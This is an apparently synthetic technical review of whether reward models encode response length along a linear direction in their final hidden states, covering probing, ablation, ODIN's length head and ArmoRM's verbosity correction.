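# Linear length directions inside language-model reward models

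## Reward scores, hidden states and what a length direction is

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score instead of text. A higher score should mean a response that people would like better. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a chatbot towards outputs that score well. They also use them to pick the best of several candidate answers and to filter training data. Errors in the scores therefore affect the chatbot. Researchers have long suspected that reward models favor length, scoring a long answer above a short one that is just as good. They first measured this by comparing scores with token counts. More recently, they have studied the vector of activations from which the model computes its score, to find out whether length lies along one direction in the space of these vectors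 and how much the score depends on that direction.

### From preference pairs to a score

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that an annotator chose and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The annotator can be a person or another AI model. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ to σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability over the N pairs:

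L = −(1/N) Σ ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the pair adds 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the pair adds 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores for the same prompt and does not include the annotator's reason for choosing a response. If longer responses won more often in the data, adding a term to the score that increases with length will lower the loss, whether or not length was the reason they won.

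The score itself comes from a very simple last step. The text passes through the layers of the language model, and each layer produces a vector of activations at every token. The final hidden state, h, is the vector at the last token of the response, where a left-to-right model has the whole text behind it. For a typical model with 8 billion parameters h holds 4,096 numbers. The reward head then applies one linear map, with a weight vector w and a constant b:

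r = w·h + b

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call a model of this kind an explicit reward model. Implicit reward models have no scalar head, so the question of alignment with w has to be asked differently for them. One example comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate scorer. Its implicit reward is β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the tuned model's probability for response y to prompt x and π_ref(y|x) is the original model's.

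The linear head makes reward models easier to study than ordinary language models in one respect. The score gap between two responses is w·(h⁺ − h⁻), since b cancels, so a feature of the text can affect the score only through the component of h along w. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) bases every measurement on this fact and treats w as the natural axis for any question about what a reward model rewards. Everything before the head is nonlinear and therefore harder to analyze.

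### Why length became a suspect

Singhal, Xu and colleagues published the best-known early measurements in *A Long Way to Go* in October 2023. They trained reward models on three preference datasets: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical forum answers (Stack) and synthetic dialogue preferences (RLCD). They generated eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between score and length within each set. The correlations averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The models had learned a strong dependence on length from data that favoured it only mildly, since the longer response was the preferred one in just 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 per cent of pairs respectively. Singhal and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on length alone. On two of the datasets, this did about as well as the learned reward.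 Its win rate over the starting model was 56 per cent on WebGPT and 64 per cent on RLCD, compared with 58 and 63 per cent for the learned reward. These win rates are weaker evidence than the correlations because they come from simulated annotators, which may have a length bias of their own.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In *Loose lips sink ships*, they plotted the model's scores for 4,000 outputs against output length and described a strong correlation.

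Rebalancing the data did not reliably fix the problem. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often at each size of length gap. On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

These results are old, and developers have since curated preference data with length bias in mind. The results also don't show the mechanism. A correlation of 0.7 could equally come from a model that in effect counts tokens or from one that scores detail or the number of worked steps, which long answers tend to have more of. The reason for looking at h is to tell these possibilities apart.

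### Directions, probes and ablation

A direction in activation space is a unit vector p. The dot product p·h measures how far a hidden state h extends along p. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode many high-level properties as directions. If length is one of them, there is a fixed p for which p·h is larger for long responses than for short ones across many prompts.

There are two common ways to find such a direction. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers fit to hidden states in order to predict a property, for instance the number of tokens. Its fitted coefficients, rescaled to norm 1, give a direction. The difference of means is simpler: average the hidden states of a long group, average those of a short group, subtract, and rescale. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use this second method, with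 verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions as the two groups:

p = (mean of h over verbose answers − mean of h over concise answers), divided by its norm

They also call the result a probe, though they fit nothing beyond the two averages. The two methods can give different vectors because a regression discounts dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, while the difference of means keeps everything that differs on average between the groups. They also contrast responses by verbosity (more words for the same content), which is narrower than raw length.

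Alignment is (p·w)/‖w‖, the cosine of the angle between p and the head's weight vector w. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A negative value means moving towards "long" lowers the score.

Ablation removes the direction from a hidden state and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

The head then scores h′ instead of h. Fein and colleagues call this null-space projection, or nulling. When they remove several directions at once, they first make them perpendicular to one another so that they don't subtract any shared part twice. Substituting h′ into the head's equation gives a new score of r − (p·w)(p·h). The subtracted term is how strongly w weighs the direction (p·w) multiplied by how far the hidden state h extends along it (p·h).

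In a simple example with two-dimensional hidden states, two long answers have the states (5, 2) and (7, 4), and two short answers have the states (2, 0) and (4, −2). The mean is (6, 3) for the long answers and (3, −1) for the short ones. Subtracting the short mean from the long mean gives (3, 4), which has norm 5, so the length direction is p = (0.6, 0.8). The head has weights w = (3, −1) and bias b = 0.

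| Answer | h | p·h | Score | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long A | (5, 2) | 4.6 | 13 | 8.4 |
| Long B | (7, 4) | 7.4 | 17 | 9.6 |
| Short A | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Short B | (4, −2) | 0.8 | 14 | 13.2 |

Any threshold on p·h between 1.2 and 4.6 separates the long answers from the short ones perfectly. Ablation reverses the order of Long B and Short B, even though the cosine between p and w is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, because those two answers lie far apart along p. If the head had w = (4, −3) instead, p·w would be zero, so ablation would change no score, although length would be just as easy to read from the states.

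### Four claims to keep apart

The toy model shows how easily one finding can be mistaken for another. "The reward model has a length direction" can mean any of the following, and each needs its own evidence.

- Length can be read from the final hidden state. The evidence is a probe that predicts length, or sorts long from short, on responses that played no part in fitting it. This is a claim about information in h, and with w = (4, −3) it holds while the score does not depend on length at all.
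- The direction is aligned with w. The evidence is a cosine clearly different from zero. Once p is known, this takes one dot product with the model's weights and no further scoring. The cosine carries no information about how widely real responses spread along p.
- Removing the direction changes scores. Given a nonzero cosine, some change follows from arithmetic alone, so the interesting results are how large it is, whether it reorders responses, and whether the model still tells good answers from bad ones afterwards. A shift that is the same for every response changes no ranking.
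- The direction accounts for a stated share of the reward. A share is always a share of the variation over some set of responses, and it depends on their spread along p as well as on the angle. Pooling responses to many prompts can give a different share from comparing responses to a single prompt.

None of the four shows whether p encodes length itself. Verbose answers differ from concise ones in more than word count, and a difference of means captures all of those differences.

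Nadaf broke the scores of two reward models into each layer's contribution along w, then swapped each layer's activations between a preferred and a rejected response and measured the actual change. The two methods ranked the layers' importance differently, with a mean rank correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. This result concerns parts of the network upstream of the head, where later layers can compensate for a swap. No later layers follow the final hidden state, so the effect of ablation there on the score is exact. Fein and colleagues sort biases by whether removing a direction reduces them, but say that this does not establish that the model represents the bias in a strictly linear form.

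### The models

Most of the direct evidence comes from seven reward models. Fein and colleagues examined five and Nadaf the other two.

| Short name | Released as | Output | Examined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | one score | Fein and colleagues |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | one score | Fein and colleagues |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | one score | Fein and colleagues |
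| AllenAI Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | one score | Fein and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | one score | Fein and colleagues |
| Skywork v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | one score | Nadaf |
| ArmoRM | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 19 scores, combined by a gate | Nadaf |

The three V2 models come from the company Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained them with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million curated preference pairs. They share a training recipe but start from different language models, so comparing them helps show how much the starting model matters. The AllenAI model comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The DeBERTa model, released in 2023 by the open-source project OpenAssistant, is older and much weaker than the other four. On RewardBench 2, a test of picking the best response, Fein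 and colleagues measured 26.4 per cent for it and between 69.8 and 89.4 per cent for the others. They also note that, unlike the other four, it had no training against length bias.

Skywork v0.2 and Skywork V2 Llama 8B are different models, despite their similar names and shared Llama 3.1 base. The v0.2 model belongs to the first generation, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained on roughly 80,000 pairs in *Skywork-Reward*. The two models have different hidden states and a different w, so a cosine measured in v0.2 can't be used as the value for V2, and an ablation result from V2 isn't direct evidence about v0.2.

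ArmoRM has no single w. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes how ArmoRM's developers froze the body of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted only a last linear layer by regression. The layer's 19 outputs, one per objective, are in effect linear probes on the existing model's hidden states. A gate then weights these outputs according to the prompt, so the direction that matters for the score changes from prompt to prompt. Nadaf uses the mean of the 19 vectors in place of w, so any cosine for ArmoRM based on that mean is an approximation.

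ArmoRM and Skywork v0.2 are also not independent of each other. In the first-generation Skywork training set described in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM's scores were used to choose the preferred response in 59,539 of 81,973 pairs, or 73 per cent. A preference for length in ArmoRM could easily have passed into Skywork's data. The same set also includes 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter biases such as a preference for longer answers, so the net effect is hard to guess. Agreement between the two models should still count for less than agreement between two models trained on unrelated data.

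All seven models have open weights, which are needed to read h and w. The largest have about 8 billion parameters. None is a frontier laboratory's internal reward model, and nobody outside those laboratories can currently check whether the same geometry holds in their models.

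## Reading length from the final hidden state with linear probes

Fein and colleagues ran the main direct test of whether a linear classifier can read length from a reward model's final hidden state, using five of the seven models above. In four of the five, the classifier distinguished long answers from short ones almost without error. The strength of this evidence depends on what the answers were and how the researchers scored the classifier.

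### The maths answers

The test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Maths suits the test because a writer can lengthen or shorten a solution without changing whether it is correct. For each problem, Fein and colleagues had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct make 100 attempts, checked the final answers, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They then prompted the same model to rewrite the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with more explanation, detail on each step and context, but the same answer.

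This gives three responses per problem. The incorrect ones average 183.9 words, the correct ones 171.1 and the rewrites 477.3. The correct solutions, which Fein and colleagues call concise, are Llama's ordinary, unshortened answers, so the contrast is between ordinary answers and padded ones.

The length direction is the difference of means between the two correct responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same question and reach the same result, so most of what h encodes about the question or about correctness should cancel. Fein and colleagues use the incorrect responses only after computing the direction, to check whether padding a correct answer changes how often a reward model prefers it to a wrong one.

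### Iterative nullspace projection

A difference of means almost always exists, even between two groups of states that overlap nearly completely. To find out whether the groups actually come apart, Fein and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 to strip protected attributes from text representations. It works like this:

1. Label the states of verbose answers 1 and those of concise answers 0, and fit a logistic regression. This estimates the probability of "verbose" as σ(c·h + a), with fitted weights c and a constant a.
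2. Measure how well c·h ranks the two groups, here by the AUC.
3. Project out the classifier's direction, ĉ = c/‖c‖, by the same subtraction as in ablation. Each state h becomes h′.
4. Fit a new logistic regression to the states h′ and measure the AUC again.

The full method repeats the last two steps until new classifiers do no better than chance. Fein and colleagues report the AUC before any removal and after the first.

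In the earlier toy example, the long answers have states (5, 2) and (7, 4), and the short ones have (2, 0) and (4, −2). The classifier with the widest margin between the groups has ĉ = (1, 1)/√2, so it scores each state by the sum of its coordinates. The sums are 7 and 11 for the long answers and 2 for both short ones, so the AUC is 1. Projecting out ĉ moves both long answers to (1.5, −1.5) and the short ones to (1, −1) and (3, −3). One short answer now lies on each side of the long ones, so the AUC is 0.5 whichever way a new classifier points. In a real model, up to 4,095 dimensions remain after the projection, and a second classifier may still be able to separate long answers from short ones in them.

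This method removes the classifier's direction ĉ, which is not necessarily the same as the difference of means p. In the toy example, the cosine between them is 0.99. Fein and colleagues do not report this cosine for the real models, although their later ablation experiments remove p.

### Results for the five reward models

The table shows the AUC before and after one removal, for length and for two other biases that Fein and colleagues tested the same way.

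| Reward model | Length: before | after | User agreement: before | after | Model style: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 | 0.491 | 0.534 | 0.732 | 0.537 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.996 | 0.509 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.659 | 0.536 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 0.999 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.489 | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.771 | 0.455 | 0.723 | 0.535 |
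| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 | 0.566 | 0.511 | 0.850 | 0.534 |

In the AllenAI model, removing one direction reduces a classifier's ability to separate verbose from concise answers from nearly perfect to chance. In the smallest Skywork model, a classifier trained after the removal still ranks a random verbose answer above a random concise one 77 per cent of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that this model encodes length along several directions.

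DeBERTa has the lowest starting AUC by a wide margin, yet it clearly gives verbose answers higher scores on these same problems. The newer models have AUCs near 1 and tend to give verbose answers lower scores. So how easily length can be read from h is a poor guide to how length affects the score.

Fein and colleagues use the other columns to argue that length is a simple bias and that sycophancy (favouring responses that agree with the user) and model style are complex ones. The sycophancy comparison is weaker than it looks because both classes consist of responses that agree with the user, one about a wrong answer and the other about a right one, whereas for length only one class has the property. A low AUC therefore means that the classifier cannot separate wrong agreement from right agreement. Agreement itself could still be perfectly readable, and Fein and colleagues suggest that the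 two kinds share a direction. A fair comparison with length would classify agreement against disagreement.

Style is a better match, and before removal it is harder to read, with a mean AUC of 0.727 against 0.966 for length. After one removal, style falls to a mean of 0.553 and length only to 0.626. By this measure, a single direction accounts for the readable part of style at least as well as it does for length, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that one direction does not capture style. Fein and colleagues also don't explain how they divided style into two classes. Elsewhere in the paper they treat it as a matter of degree, measured by how much more likely a response is under one language model than under others.

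Their hedging test is a more useful comparison. Every response in one class opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the other class stated the same answer outright. The AUC was 1.000 in two models but only 0.869 in Skywork V2 Llama 8B and 0.812 in DeBERTa. So even a perfectly regular difference between texts doesn't guarantee an AUC near 1 at the last token, which counts in favour of the length result.

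### Held-out data and shuffled labels

High-dimensional states are easy to separate. If n points lie in general position in d dimensions and n is at most d + 1, some hyperplane separates them perfectly under any labelling. Fein and colleagues do not give the number of problems behind the length AUCs, but three of the four probe sets they list for their other experiments have 500 examples. Five hundred problems would give 1,000 states, and states in the 8-billion-parameter models have 4,096 dimensions. A logistic regression with unconstrained weights could then separate verbose from concise answers perfectly in the data used to fit it, and could do the same if the labels were random.

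Researchers take two standard precautions against this. One is to score the classifier on examples it has not seen. For instance, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies models that reason in text, divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe is scored on a state from a chain of reasoning it trained on. Splitting by question would matter for the maths answers too, because each verbose answer is a rewrite of a concise one. The other precaution is to train the same classifier on randomly shuffled labels as a control and report how well it does.

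Fein and colleagues report neither a held-out split nor a random-label control for these AUCs. They write that the classifiers used the same labelled splits as the difference-of-means directions, so they may have fitted and scored the classifiers on the same examples.

An unconstrained classifier scored on its own thousand training states would reach an AUC of 1.000 for every bias in the 8-billion-parameter models, even after losing one of the 4,096 dimensions. But the reported AUC for length falls to 0.509 in the AllenAI model, and the AUC for sycophancy falls as low as 0.378, which is well below chance and hard to produce on data that the classifier was fitted to. Fein and colleagues may therefore have held out some examples without mentioning it, or penalised large weights heavily. Either way, the length result would probably survive a proper held-out test, since it stands so far above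 the other biases. This is an inference from the reported AUCs, though, and a stated protocol would have been better.

### Length, or the marks of rewriting

Even if the AUC of 1.000 is held out, it shows only that h separates texts of about 171 words from texts of about 477, a factor of 2.8. Any feature that switches on around 300 words would do this, even if it couldn't distinguish 150 words from 180, or 500 from 900. Candidate answers to one prompt are often that close in length. Predicting the number of tokens, with the error measured in tokens, is a much harder task and would be more informative. The data for it already exist, since the 100 attempts per problem must include unrewritten correct solutions of many lengths, but Fein and colleagues report no such regression.

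In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida use graded correlations rather than yes-or-no classification. They look for neurons in reward models whose activations correlate strongly with predefined bias attributes, then suppress those signals. They give response length as the standard example of a spurious feature. A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector, so this search is narrower than one over all directions.

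The rewriting is a bigger problem than the coarse scale. The prompt asked for explanation, detail and context as well as words, so the two groups differ in all of these. They may also differ in how they end, which matters because h comes from the last token. If the rewrites tend to close with a summary sentence, for example, a probe could use that to separate the groups even if h does not represent length.

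Fein and colleagues built a second length direction without rewriting responses. They sampled 64 responses from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of 293 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and contrasted the two longest responses to each prompt with the two shortest. The longest responses probably still contain more content than the shortest, but no prompt told the model to pad. They used this direction to correct scores but report neither its AUC nor its cosine with the maths direction. They built it because they found that the choice of dataset matters for open-ended prompts, which is a reason to doubt that the maths direction captures length in general.

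### Length in models that write text

For models that generate text, researchers have fitted regressions to measured response lengths. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to obey instructions such as "write 300 words", and used linear probes to see what the training had changed. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 100 prompts in Chinese and English, with targets between 128 and 512 words, and recorded the actual length of each response. For each layer, they fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) from the hidden state to that length. They scored the fit by the correlation between predicted and actual length under five-fold cross-validation.

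At the last token of the response, a linear probe can read length from layer 2 of 28 and from every later layer. At the first token, before the response is written, the correlation is negligible in the shallow layers and rises sharply around layer 10. Zhang and colleagues interpret the signal in the shallow layers as a running count of the text so far and the signal in the deeper layers as a plan for the text to come. Their sample is small, and they plot the correlations without stating values.

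Every prompt names a target length, so a probe could pick up the request instead of the length of the text. This confound doesn't explain the result at layer 2, because the prompt is also available at the first token, where a layer 2 probe finds almost nothing. The layer 2 signal at the last token must therefore come mainly from the response itself. The confound is a real worry at deeper layers, where the target length may well contribute. A reward head also takes its input from the last token of a finished response, so this result bears more closely on reward models than any other probing work on generators.

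Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, studied the opposite quantity, the number of tokens still to come. They ran three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets, from counting exercises to long reasoning problems, and fitted a linear regression to the concatenated hidden states of all layers. On separate evaluation splits, the regression had lower error than a baseline that always predicts the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that they ran.

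Merzouk and colleagues ran controls of a kind that the reward-model AUCs lack. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the probe's mean error was 34.5 tokens, against 70.2 for always guessing the median, 66.5 for a probe trained on targets shuffled across each batch, and 67.6 for one trained on targets shuffled within each response. They also tried to predict total length from the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any text. The probe's error was 42.3 tokens, against 58.7 for the median and 50.5 for a regression on surface features of the prompt, such as length and vocabulary. The regression thus achieved about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

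Probes that Merzouk and colleagues trained on GSM8K beat the median baseline on only 9 of 14 tests with other datasets. The result depended heavily on the model, with 6 successes out of 6 for Olmo-3-7B but 1 out of 4 for Llama-3.1-8B. This bears on the maths direction in reward models, because it shows that a linear readout of length fitted to grade-school maths can fail on other text even when it works well on maths. Passing these tests requires predicting the number of tokens accurately, so a probe with roughly the right direction but the wrong scale would also fail.

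The other concerns single words. In Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", where a model typically stops to correct itself. The model may have represented the extra work ahead, but Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe could also have put weight on the word itself, because long remainders tend to follow it. As with the rewritten maths answers, the worry is that a direction that predicts length well may consist partly of wording that goes with length.

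### Did reward models inherit the direction?

A reward model usually starts as one of these generators. Developers replace the output layer with a scalar head and continue training on preference pairs. The AllenAI reward model's name includes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three models in which Merzouk and colleagues found information about remaining length. If the starting model already encodes length at the last token, preference training doesn't have to create that information, and there is no particular reason for the Bradley-Terry loss to erase it. The simplest explanation for an AUC of 0.996 is that most of the information came from the starting model and that preference training mainly determined how the head weights it.

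The results for the five reward models fit this loosely. The three Skywork V2 models share a training recipe, but the amount of length still readable after one removal differs considerably between them (0.587, 0.655 and 0.770), so something about the starting model matters. The two Llama-based models come from different developers but have similar AUCs before removal and fairly similar ones after it. Five models are too few to conclude much, and the Skywork models differ in size as well as starting model.

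None of this shows that the length direction in a reward model is the same one as in its starting model. Preference training usually changes the whole network as well as the head, and it could strengthen an existing length feature, rotate it or build a separate one for verbosity. Remaining length is zero at the last token of every finished response, so the remaining-length direction that Merzouk and colleagues found can't by itself separate verbose from concise answers there. The running count in *LARFT* is a better candidate, but that evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not the starting model of any of the five reward models.

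A model can also fail to use information that a probe can read. Zhang and colleagues trained four generators to count the words in a text. This training alone barely changed how well the models kept to a requested length. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B's score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's went from 40.9 to 40.7. Learning to count improved length control only after further training that rewarded correct length. Merzouk and colleagues likewise caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

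Testing directly whether the reward model inherits its length direction from the language model would take little compute. One could fit the same held-out length regression to the final hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the AllenAI reward model for the same answers, then compare the errors and the two directions. Fein and colleagues probed only finished reward models, and the other two groups probed only generators.

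## Reward models trained with a separate length output

Some developers deliberately build a length direction into a reward model by adding a linear output meant to capture length or verbosity. They then discard that output, subtract it or control its weight. These models show how much a linear output can capture when it is trained to do so, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary reward models, which have a single head and no loss term for length.

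### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, introduced the two-headed design. A quality head with weights w_Q and a length head with weights w_L both act on the final hidden state, giving r_Q = w_Q·h and r_L = w_L·h. During training the reward is the sum r_Q + r_L. Afterwards the developers throw away r_L and use r_Q alone. The loss has three terms:

- The ranking term is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to r_Q + r_L.
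- The length term is |ρ(r_Q, T)| − ρ(r_L, T), where T is the number of tokens in the response and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. Its minimum is −1, when r_L tracks T perfectly and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. The loss includes this term once for the chosen responses and once for the rejected ones.
- The orthogonality term is |w_Q·w_L|, which is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular.

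All three terms have weight 1 in the main model. Chen and colleagues also normalise the weight vectors, because otherwise training could minimise the orthogonality term by shrinking w_Q to zero.

The sum of two linear heads is a single linear head with weights w_Q + w_L. Adding any vector to w_Q and subtracting it from w_L leaves the ranking term unchanged, so only the other two terms determine which head encodes length.

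Perpendicular weights don't guarantee uncorrelated outputs. For example, heads with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but on the four toy states from earlier, (5, 2), (7, 4), (2, 0) and (4, −2), their outputs have a correlation of 0.74 because the two coordinates of h tend to rise together. Getting both perpendicular weights and uncorrelated outputs may require different hidden states as well as different heads. ODIN's training can change both, since it updates every parameter in the network.

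Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and trained on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Bu, Huo and colleagues later retrained ODIN from the same chatbot on WebGPT in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025). The table compares ODIN's quality head with an ordinary reward model in both experiments. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the longer response higher.

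| Data and model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy (%) | Model favours longer, annotators did too | Model favours longer, annotators did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, ordinary | 0.42 | 70.1 | 86.8 | 60.7 |
| OpenAssistant, ODIN | 0.01 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 54.6 |
| WebGPT, ordinary | 0.51 | 62.2 | 80.6 | 64.2 |
| WebGPT, ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

On OpenAssistant the correlation with length almost disappears, but the preference for longer responses remains. Annotators chose the longer response in 66 per cent of the test pairs. That share and the last two columns imply that the ordinary model scores the longer response higher in about 78 per cent of pairs and ODIN's quality head in about 73 per cent, both above the annotators' rate. The two measures probably differ because the correlation pools responses to different prompts, while each preference pair compares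 two responses to the same prompt. A score can be uncorrelated with length over the whole pool and still rise with length within most prompts. On WebGPT the preference did disappear, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

The orthogonality term made little difference to these measurements. With the length term alone, the rank correlation on OpenAssistant was already −0.04 and accuracy was 70.1 per cent. But Chen and colleagues report better chatbots with the orthogonality term.

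All of these correlations are for the quality head. Chen and colleagues give no figure for how well the length head tracks length on held-out responses, the most important measurement here. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper on side effects of bias corrections, also describes ODIN's result as a near-zero correlation for the quality head. The length head probably tracks length well, since probes can easily recover length from ordinary reward models, but the published evidence for this is indirect.

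### Why ODIN's geometry does not carry over

If a length head predicted token counts well on new text, that would show that a linear function can read length from the final hidden state while the state keeps the information needed to rank responses. An ordinary reward model might not arrange its states in the same way, because ODIN's length term can change every layer of the network.

The angle transfers even less to ordinary reward models, because the loss sets it directly. If training makes the quality head w_Q and the length head w_L perpendicular with equal norms, the cosine of w_L is 0 with w_Q but 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the summed head w_Q + w_L. The hidden states are identical in the two cases, which differ only in whether the developers keep the length head. An ordinary reward model resembles the summed head more closely, since it has to fit preferences with a single vector and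 no penalty for using length. Its cosine could still be anything, because no term in its loss makes one part of w track length.

The scores from ODIN's quality head become correlated with length on other datasets. For the version trained on WebGPT, Bu and colleagues report correlations of 0.10 on technical forum answers and 0.23 on helpful and harmless dialogue, still lower than the ordinary model's 0.36 and 0.66. The reduction also depended on the starting model. With Vicuna-13B, ODIN lowered the correlation on WebGPT only from 0.27 to 0.23.

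*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) reimplemented ODIN on a smaller model, OpenLLaMA-3B. In its plots, reward depends much less on length than it does in an ordinary reward model. However, on the first version of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the reimplementation averaged 49.6 per cent and the ordinary model 48.6. A score that carried no information about the response would also be uncorrelated with length, so this replication adds little evidence.

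Kim and colleagues also object more generally that ODIN never varies length while holding content fixed, so it may suppress features of style without separating verbosity from content. The same problem affects the length head, whose output could correlate with T because it tracks something else that long answers contain, such as worked steps.

Another objection is that a linear output may miss part of the bias. *CoLD* (2025) describes a correction for process reward models, which score individual steps of a mathematical solution. It combines an explicit length penalty with a learned bias estimator, on the grounds that redundant phrasing and wordy transitions affect scores through non-linear features. This is a reasonable argument against correcting scores with token counts alone, but a weaker argument against using linear directions in h, because the layers before the head are non-linear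 and could turn a complicated property of the text into a linear feature of h.

### ArmoRM's verbosity objective

ArmoRM is a closer test of an ordinary reward model, because its body stayed frozen and the verbosity output could use only the information in h after preference training. Its developers fitted the 19 outputs on eight datasets of absolute ratings, which grade each response separately. Five outputs predict HelpSteer ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Five predict UltraFeedback ratings, including honesty and truthfulness, five concern code, and four cover safety and overall quality.

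The verbosity objective measures how wordy annotators judged a response to be, not its token count. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer* (2023) define a low-verbosity response as one that is "direct to the point without extra wordings", and annotators rated verbosity on a five-point scale. A long answer to a question that needs one could therefore get a low rating. ArmoRM's vector w_verb should be closer to a direction for padding than to one for raw length, though the two probably overlap a great deal.

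Most of the other objectives turned out to correlate highly with verbosity. The gate that combines the objectives can't cancel this, because its weights are never negative and sum to 1. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* therefore adjusts each objective before the gate combines them:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verb

Here r_i is the output for objective i and r_verb is the output for verbosity. The developers choose each λ_i so that the Spearman rank correlation between r_i′ and r_verb is zero on UltraFeedback. With a Pearson correlation, λ_i would be the slope from regressing r_i on r_verb, which is Cov(r_i, r_verb)/Var(r_verb).

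Human ratings don't obviously explain why the objectives were so strongly correlated with verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that rated verbosity and rated helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.26 in the HelpSteer dataset and 0.06 in its successor, HelpSteer2. Response length had a correlation of 0.08 with helpfulness in the newer set. ArmoRM's stronger correlations may come from the AI-generated ratings in UltraFeedback, or from the frozen body if its states tend to move along several objectives at once as answers get wordier. The correlations come from different sets of responses, so this comparison is only suggestive.

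Since every output is linear in h, each adjusted objective still has a single weight vector, w_i − λ_i w_verb. Removing the correlation with the verbosity output is different from removing the verbosity direction from the weights. In the toy example, let w_i = (1, 0) and w_verb = (0, 1). The Pearson version gives a slope of 0.6, so the adjusted weights are (1, −0.6). The outputs are now uncorrelated, but the cosine between the adjusted weights and w_verb has gone from 0 to −0.51, because the negative weight on verbosity offsets the first coordinate's correlation with it. A negative cosine in a real reward model could arise in the same way, and wouldn't by itself mean that wordier answers score lower.

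The gate then mixes the adjusted objectives. If g_i(x) is its weight on objective i for prompt x, the final score has the effective weight vector:

w(x) = Σ g_i(x) w_i − (Σ g_i(x) λ_i) w_verb

How much verbosity ArmoRM subtracts depends on the prompt. Nadaf's alignment figure is based on a fixed average, which may leave out this subtraction.

The ArmoRM paper reports no held-out error for w_verb, so its accuracy as a readout of verbosity is unclear. Overfitting is less of a concern than with the small probe sets discussed earlier, because HelpSteer supplied about 35,000 rated responses for a state of 4,096 dimensions. The paper evaluates only the final score, which reached 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the original Bradley-Terry model. That gain reflects all 19 objectives and the gate, so it can't validate w_verb.

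### Length weights that change with the prompt

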